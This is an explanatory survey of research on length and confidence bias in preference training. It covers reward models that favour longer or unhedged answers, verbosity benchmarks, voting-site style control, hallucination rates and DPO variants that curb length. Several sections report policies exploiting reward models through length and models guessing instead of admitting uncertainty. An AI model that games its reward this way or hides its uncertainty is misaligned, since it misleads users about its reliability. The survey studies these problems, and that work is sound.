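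The overcorrection may be limited to this kind of test. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, all four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers may be better on that benchmark, so these correlations don't prove verbosity bias, but they are evidence against the models penalizing length in general.

### Reward models and hedged answers

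Fein and colleagues also compared direct answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a good reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall, often by a wide margin. One Skywork model chose the hedged version of wrong answers to mathematics questions only 0.7% of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, where it chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

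Hedging also put correct answers at a disadvantage. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the reward models' accuracy was on average 22.6 percentage points lower than when both were direct. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. An uncertain policy would therefore usually get a higher reward by leaving out the hedge, whether or not its answer is right. This resembles the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks, although here the penalty is for expressing doubt rather than for declining to answer.

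### Removing a direction from the reward model

The fix that Fein and colleagues propose needs no retraining. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector h. To find the direction that corresponds to verbosity, they average h over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. They then remove that direction, p, from every activation vector:

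h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point along p. α sets how much of that component to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it.

Suppose p · h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one, and the reward model's final layer multiplies this component by 0.5. The component then adds 1.5 points to the verbose answer's score and 0.5 to the concise one's. Removing it eliminates the verbose answer's one-point advantage. If the final layer multiplied the component by −0.5 instead, removing it would eliminate a one-point penalty, so the same procedure can correct a bias for or against verbosity. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model picked the correct solution, before and after the removal.

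| Reward model | Concise correct, before → after | Verbose correct, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The gap between concise and verbose solutions narrowed in every model, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its bias but still couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

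Fein and colleagues removed a hedging direction in the same way, and the average accuracy penalty for hedged correct answers fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The drawback was that even on questions where a reward model could identify the correct answer, it now preferred the direct version to the hedged one in only 56% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Before the removal, the four newer models had preferred the direct version in at least 84% of pairs.

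A related test shows that fully removing a reward model's confidence directions can do harm. Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether that model could answer the question correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The method also failed to fix sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong.

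They also ran a test closer to deployment, in which each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same question. On held-out school mathematics, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no newer model changed by more than 0.2 points. A modern reward model can therefore have a large bias on constructed pairs that makes little difference to which answers it selects in practice.

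### How little data it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily preference data can make a reward model favor formatting. They started with a version of UltraFeedback in which no answer used the format being tested, then added pairs in which the chosen answer contained a list and the rejected one was the same answer without the list format.

A reward model trained on the original data preferred lists in 51.0% of test pairs whose responses differed only in whether they used a list. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the original number, and to 77.5% at 0.7%, which was at most about 500 pairs. The preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0% at 0.7%.

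Length may be just as easy to teach, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the added pairs differed in only one feature. In ordinary data, length varies along with content, and some pairs favour the shorter answer.

Removing every pair with bold text or lists from the ordinary UltraFeedback data brought both preferences close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, from 71.4% to 64.4%. Changing how the reward model was trained worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave it two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and trained the quality output not to correlate with the amount of formatting. This also brought both preferences close to 50%, with 72.8% accuracy on the same questions.

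### From verdicts to policies

None of these preferences determines what a policy will learn. Fein and colleagues did not train policies, and they note that the starting policy, the algorithm and the sampling method may all matter. Most of the tests measure only which answer wins, but the RLHF optimum also depends on the size of the reward difference.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies, and the reward models' test scores did not fully predict how much formatting those policies used. After DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model with almost no bias towards lists, a Llama 3 policy still used more lists and bold text than before. Lists may have been more common in answers that the reward model scored higher for other reasons. With a reward model biased towards both formats, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers increased the formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

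## What deployed models show

Preference training is now routine for chat assistants, so released models are an obvious place to look for length growth and unsupported claims. Many write hundreds of characters more than a simple question needs, and voters tend to choose longer answers. Some of the strongest models guess on half or more of the questions they fail to answer correctly. However, the wordier models don't seem to guess more, and it is hard to trace either behavior to preference training.

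### Surplus text on simple prompts

YapBench measures how much a model writes when a few words would do. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 such prompts: 60 unclear messages such as "help" or "42", 126 questions about a single fact, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's excess on a prompt, in characters, is:

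excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

When a model is asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius, the shortest sufficient answer is "0". A 147-character answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities has an excess of 146 characters. The count leaves out hidden reasoning and formatting marks. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median excess in the three groups of prompts, so a few very long answers have little effect on it.

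Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models in January 2026, counting some models' reasoning modes separately. The table gives a selection.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |
| GLM-4.6 | 931 | 1,064 | 410.5 | 1,317.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 896 | 568.5 | 585 | 1,535.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
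| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |

GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote the most surplus text, followed by its successor GLM-4.6 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote the least.

The same model can be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 gave the shortest answers of any model to factual questions but wrote far more in reply to unclear messages. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and Jackie Robinson's jersey number, among other things.

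More capable models don't seem to need surplus text. GLM-4.5 had the highest YapIndex, but GLM-4.7, two versions later, had the fourth-lowest. Borisov and colleagues find that YapIndex rises slightly with release date, but the correlation is only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be due to chance.

The extra text is often true, but it leaves more room for mistakes, and YapBench doesn't check its accuracy. When asked about the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger than Mercury.

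Borisov and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that consumer chat products normally add, so users of those products may see shorter or longer answers. The January results also predate the current flagship models.

### Longer answers and public votes

Some sites where people vote on anonymous answers, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), include length and formatting in the regression that ranks the models, a method known as style control:

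P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ_length · d_length + γ_lists · d_lists + … )

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, each d is the standardised difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a fitted coefficient. The length-controlled win rate applies the same idea to a model judge's verdicts.

The most recent large analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Its full regression used about 127,000 votes on 116 models. After adjustment for formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, a lead of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. The figure was 44.6% in comparisons of shorter answers and 6.3% in comparisons of longer ones. Voters may stop caring about additional detail once an answer has enough.

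Arena's estimates are larger. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control to the site, reported a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) reported 0.238 for length. A coefficient of 0.249 means that a lead of one standard deviation in length raises the odds of winning by 28%, so a 50% chance of winning becomes 56%.

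The two sites' figures aren't directly comparable. Arena divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference and also adjust for more features that overlap with length.

In August 2024, style control moved some models a long way in Arena's overall ranking:

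| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting alone helped Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so a regression that omits length attributes some of length's effect to formatting. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

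The shifts on Compar:IA were even larger. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

But the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, and the fully adjusted one at 0.64. The adjusted ranking also did worse on five of six narrower benchmarks. None of these differences was statistically clear, but they don't support the idea that the adjustment reveals a model's real ability. Like the length-controlled win rate, style control can remove real quality along with the effect of length, as LMSYS acknowledges.

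*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control barely weakened the correlation between answer length and rating among ten experimental models trained by AI agents. The longer answer won 72% of 999 votes. The correlation between a model's median answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after. Either the better models in this group wrote longer answers, or style control left much of the effect of length in the ratings.

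According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control to its search ranking by default.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

AA-Omniscience measures hallucination more directly than votes, which don't show whether an answer is true. Its hallucination rate is how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

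Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, published these figures in October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate varies with the effort setting as well as the model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

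A model can have a high hallucination rate even if most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, shows that a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Its rate is 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

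How often a model guesses can change quickly between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both, 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. The rate fell because the newer model declined more often when it lacked the answer.

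OpenAI's rates have gone up and down. GPT-5's rate was 81%. GPT-5.1's was 51%, according to Mr Branding (2025), a blog that repeated the firm's figures. GPT-5.5's rate was back up at 86%, as The Decoder reported, although the model had the highest accuracy of any at the time. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

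OpenAI's own figures are much lower. Its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed this to 2% within about three hours, and lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Both versions show a large improvement over the previous model, but the size of the revision is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

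A low hallucination rate reported by a company and a high AA-Omniscience rate can both be correct. If a model answers 95% of the company's test questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, about 3% of all its answers are wrong.

### Do wordier models guess more?

At least six models have results on both YapBench and the original version of AA-Omniscience.

| Model | YapIndex | Excess on single facts | Hallucination rate |
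| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333 | 125 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 130 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 86.5 | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 121 | 46 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 8.5 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 50.5 | 58% |

The rates for Sonnet and Opus come from Mr Branding. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro is inferred from its successor's rate of 50%, which The Decoder reported, and the 38-point fall between the two models.

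If anything, the wordier models guessed less often. The rank correlation between YapIndex and hallucination rate is −0.6, but six models are too few to rule out chance, and three come from one company. Haiku, the wordiest, guessed least often. GPT-5, which gave the shortest factual answers of all the models on YapBench, guessed on 81% of the questions it didn't get right.

This comparison provides little evidence about whether length causes unsupported claims. AA-Omniscience measures whether a model guesses or declines, and a model can guess in one word. Caution can even make an answer longer, since explaining why the model is unsure takes more words than guessing. Measuring factual precision in long answers would be a better test.

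### Why the cause is unclear

None of these observations isolates the effect of preference training. Developers of the leading models keep their training details secret, and the models also differ in size, pretraining text and reasoning training. Gemini 3.1 Pro may decline more often because Google changed its preference pairs, penalised wrong answers in reinforcement learning, or added examples of declining to the supervised fine-tuning, and the test results would look the same in each case.

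An incident on Arena in April 2025 comes closer to a natural experiment. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it had released to the public. Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Arena adjusted its ranking for length, formatting, emojis and tone, the entry dropped. This drop would be expected if Meta's customisation had encouraged a style that voters like. But the public version might have dropped as well, and the result doesn't show what Meta changed in training.

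A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after preference training. That is possible for OLMo 2, whose developers have published its intermediate versions, but YapBench includes only the final one.

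## Training experiments on length: its causes, and changes to the algorithm

Researchers study why answers get longer by training the same starting model several times, changing one part of the process each time. Singhal and colleagues did this in 2023 and traced most of the increase in length to the reward model. Other groups then changed the reward model or the DPO loss, and several of their methods produce shorter answers with equal or better win rates. Only some of the studies tested truthfulness, and none counted the unsupported claims in long answers.

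### How much of the reward comes from length

Singhal and colleagues used three datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT has human judgments. Stack pairs answers from StackExchange's technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD consists of conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one of them after being told to be unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO. Answers got longer on all three datasets, with the average rising from 203 tokens to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

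They then sorted the answers from before and after PPO into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. The reward within bands should rise if the policy has learned to write better answers of the same length, but not if it has only learned to write longer ones. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so 2% of the gain remained when length was held fixed. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

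The 2% figure is fragile because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. In a second run, a KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%. The figure for Stack is high because its answers were already close to the 256-token limit before training, so PPO could gain little reward by lengthening them.

### A reward for length alone

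In the next experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. The table shows how often a panel of raters simulated with OpenAI models preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

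| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. With 500 test prompts per dataset, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

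The raters' verbosity bias can't fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on the length reward did, but those answers won much less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so a policy trained with that penalty has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Removing the penalty eliminated most of the gain on RLCD and some of it on WebGPT, which fits this explanation.

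The experiment shows that a higher win rate is poor evidence that the learned reward models captured anything beyond length, though it doesn't prove that they captured only length.

### Restraining PPO

Singhal and colleagues also tried four ways of holding length down during PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards using their running mean and standard deviation, left long answers out of the updates, or added a length penalty. The penalty version adds this term to the reward:

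(1 − length / N) × standard deviation of recent rewards

N is the starting model's average length, so the term is negative for any answer longer than that. Each cell in the table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
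| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |

In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training. The successful runs all still produced longer answers than the starting model. On WebGPT, however, two of the changes cut length by almost half and lowered the win rate by only one or two points, so most of the tokens that standard PPO added there made little difference even to the simulated raters.

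### Balancing the preference pairs

The labels favour longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models trained on those labels had a much stronger bias towards length, even before any policy training started. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

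One remedy is to balance the data by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens, then discarded pairs from each group until the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter.

| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's average length | Win rate against standard PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
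| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 | 44% |

Balancing worked very well on Stack, where the policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's 203 tokens and the simulated raters preferred them to those from standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance without the length cue, so it had learned little else from those pairs. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed even though the balanced pairs no longer favoured longer answers overall.

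Adding pairs had milder effects than discarding them. Singhal and colleagues paired rejected answers with good answers to other questions and marked the rejected ones as preferred, which teaches the reward model to check relevance. Adding 25% more data of this kind lowered correlations with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 and did not reduce accuracy on any dataset. WebGPT answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, with a win rate of 49% against standard PPO. On Stack, length hardly changed, but the win rate was 58%. On RLCD, answers grew to 112 tokens and won only 44% of comparisons.

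No single change worked on all three datasets. Only the two runs on Stack with altered data beat standard PPO by a statistically significant margin.

Another of their checks suggests that PPO follows the reward model instead of lengthening answers on its own. They trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training with PPO against it did not make answers longer.

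### Easy examples

To see why balancing can fail, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each pair over five passes through the training data. They measured confidence as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and averaged it over the last four passes.

For most pairs the average stayed near zero, so the reward model barely learned to tell the two answers apart. When it was highly confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset where length explained most of the reward gain.

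Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of "easy" pairs, which can be ranked correctly by length alone, may dominate what the reward model learns. This makes sense for a weak reward model, which may be unable to identify the correct one of two explanations of binocular vision but can always detect the longer one.

Removing the easy pairs did not solve the problem, though. Retraining on roughly the half of the data with low confidence reduced the correlation with length only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets. If a few bad pairs were the whole cause, the correlation should have fallen much further. The difficulty of the remaining pairs probably matters too, because a reward model that can't learn anything deeper from them relies on length instead.

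### Reward models with a separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the pairs and changed the reward model. Theirs outputs two numbers for each answer, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict the rater's choice, as in an ordinary reward model. An extra loss separates them:

| correlation(r_Q, length) | − correlation(r_L, length)

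Minimising this pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another term keeps the two output directions at right angles. The developers then discard the length score and use only r_Q to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

With a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and about 22,000 human-labelled pairs, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the chosen answer was longer in 66% of them.

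Splitting those pairs by length shows that some of the bias remained. When the chosen answer was longer, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When it was shorter, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. The extra loss measures correlation across a whole batch, in which most answers respond to different prompts. A preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt can therefore remain even when the overall correlation is near zero.

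Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at the same average length. This controls for length more directly than a regression on the verdicts, because the judge sees answers that are about equally long. From 210 tokens upwards, GPT-4 preferred the best policies trained with the quality score to the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model. This held for PPO and for a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, even when the ordinary reward model was combined with a length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight students who compared answers of matched average length also preferred the policies trained with the quality score.

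These results date from early 2024, and newer reward models may need a different correction. Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that several recent models underrate verbose solutions in school mathematics, so penalizing length further could do harm there.

### A length term in the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, but it can also lengthen answers. In a short appendix experiment, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised average length from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases were smaller than with PPO.

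Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied this growth in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two sets of human preferences, Anthropic's HH dialogues and TL;DR's summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers in HH averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. DPO turned this small difference into answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β gave longer answers, as the amplification formula predicts.

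Their remedy, length-regularised DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts α from the reward for every token, so that an answer of length |y| loses α|y|. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty gives:

L = − average of log σ( Δ + α|y_c| − α|y_r| )

Δ is the same difference in implicit rewards as in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is longer, the added term makes the loss smaller from the start, so training pushes less hard on that pair. With α = 0.01 and a length difference of 50 tokens, the term is 0.5 if the chosen answer is longer, and the pair starts training with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is shorter, the term is −0.5 and the starting weight is 0.62.

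The penalty brought average length close to the starting model's on both datasets. Judged by GPT-4, the regularised answers won slightly more often on HH and slightly less often on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Ordinary DPO can also give short answers if β is large, because the policy then stays near the starting model, but at the same average length, regularised policies with a smaller β had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR.

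In one HH run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The regularised run kept improving for two full passes and finished with the higher win rate at almost half the length. Park and colleagues infer that ordinary DPO exploits length early and then fails to learn subtler features.

They also argue that the growth happens because the policy moves outside the range of its training data. DPO's implicit reward had almost no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in that reward on the trained policies' own answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because longer answers would tend to get a larger reward whether or not training had taught the policy to prefer length. A policy that has moved away from its starting model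 tends to write tokens that have become more probable, so their log-ratios are positive on average, and the total grows with the number of tokens.

### Counting fewer tokens

SamPO and LD-DPO keep the DPO loss but reduce the contribution of the longer answer's extra tokens. SamPO does this by sampling the same number of tokens from both answers. To test it, Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 27,000 pairs whose chosen answer is longer and 27,000 whose chosen answer is shorter, then trained the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each half.

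Before training, the model averaged 49.7 over five benchmarks. Ordinary DPO raised the average to 51.0 when trained on the half of the pairs with longer chosen answers, but lowered it to 40.6 when trained on the half with shorter chosen answers. Training on the shorter half also lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO, trained on the same pairs, averaged 49.7 and scored 33.9 on IFEval.

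The collapse alone is weak evidence about the effect of DPO's summation, because the two halves differ in content as well as length, and pairs in which the shorter answer always wins teach brevity directly. The recovery with SamPO is better evidence because only the loss changed. It shows that the way DPO adds up tokens can affect a real training run, which could not be determined from the algebra.

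On the full UltraFeedback data, Tulu 2 gave these results on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Average tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 262 | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% |
| DPO, repeated rounds | 400 | 14.2% |
| Length-regularised DPO | 250 | 13.4% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% |
| SamPO, repeated rounds | 347 | 17.5% |

SamPO removed only about a third of the growth in response length that DPO caused, while length-regularised DPO removed all of it but had a lower win rate. In the repeated rounds, Lu and colleagues replaced the frozen reference model with the latest policy and trained again. This made responses from ordinary DPO even longer but had much less effect on those from SamPO.

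Results with Pythia were less consistent. On HH, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and its win rate against the starting model was 82.8%, compared with DPO's 74.5%. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54. Length-regularised DPO barely shortened the HH answers, to 246 tokens, which contradicts Park and colleagues' result with the same model and dataset. Lu and colleagues list the same length, to two decimal places, for an unrelated method, so the figure may be a mistake.

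Liu, Bai and colleagues tested LD-DPO, which gives the extra tokens a reduced weight α, on six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. On AlpacaEval, LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, and for all six models they were also shorter than the starting model's. LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate of the methods they compared.

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers much shorter, but lowering it further had little effect on length. Win rates peaked at 0.5 and fell at lower values. Ignoring the extra tokens completely therefore discards useful information, as one would expect if some of the extra text contains real reasons for the rater's choice.

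A second check did not support the argument by Liu, Bai and colleagues that DPO grows verbose mainly because it learns so strongly from long chosen answers. Applying the discount only to chosen answers cut the average length from 393 tokens to 352, nearly the same as applying it only to rejected answers, which cut it to 351. Applying it to both cut the average to 308.

### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dispensed with the reference model and used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its reward:

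L = − average of log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π_θ(y_c | x) − (β/|y_r|) log π_θ(y_r | x) − γ )

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. With β = 2, an answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 gets a reward of −1, whether it has 50 tokens or 500.

Dividing by length is essential to this method. When Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without it, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Ordinary DPO is less affected by the lack of this division because a long answer is improbable under both the policy and the reference model, so the ratio of their probabilities cancels much of the effect of length.

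Dividing by length restrains growth here, but Liu, Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can encourage growth in GRPO. In both algorithms, the division reduces how much training raises or lowers the probability of each token in a long answer. This limits growth if long answers are mostly the chosen ones, as in UltraFeedback, but if they are mostly wrong, it weakens the penalty that would make them less likely.

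SimPO does not reliably give shorter answers than DPO. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. With Gemma 2 9B, SimPO increased the average answer length from 1,571 to 1,833 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%.

It can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia with SimPO on HH, the average answer shrank to 15 tokens. Where the dataset's preferred reply was an offer to give some links, the SimPO policy wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO policy's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. A judge's win rate can therefore miss answers that are too short as well as too long.

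### The same model in three studies

Three of the groups trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives average length before and after DPO, then length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Study | Length, start → DPO | Start | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues | 1,899 → 1,837 characters | 26.0% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | – | – |
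| Lu and colleagues | 421 → 422 tokens | 22.9% | 23.2% | 27.4% | 31.3% | 32.0% | – |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues | 326 → 393 tokens | 38.3% | 40.2% | 41.1% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% |

In each study, the researchers' own method performed best. Uneven tuning may be part of the reason. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but list a single setting for SimPO, which did worse than ordinary DPO in their experiments. Meng and colleagues tuned all their baselines and found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over the original. Length-regularised DPO, which none of the three groups invented, beat DPO in all three studies, though by less than a point in two.

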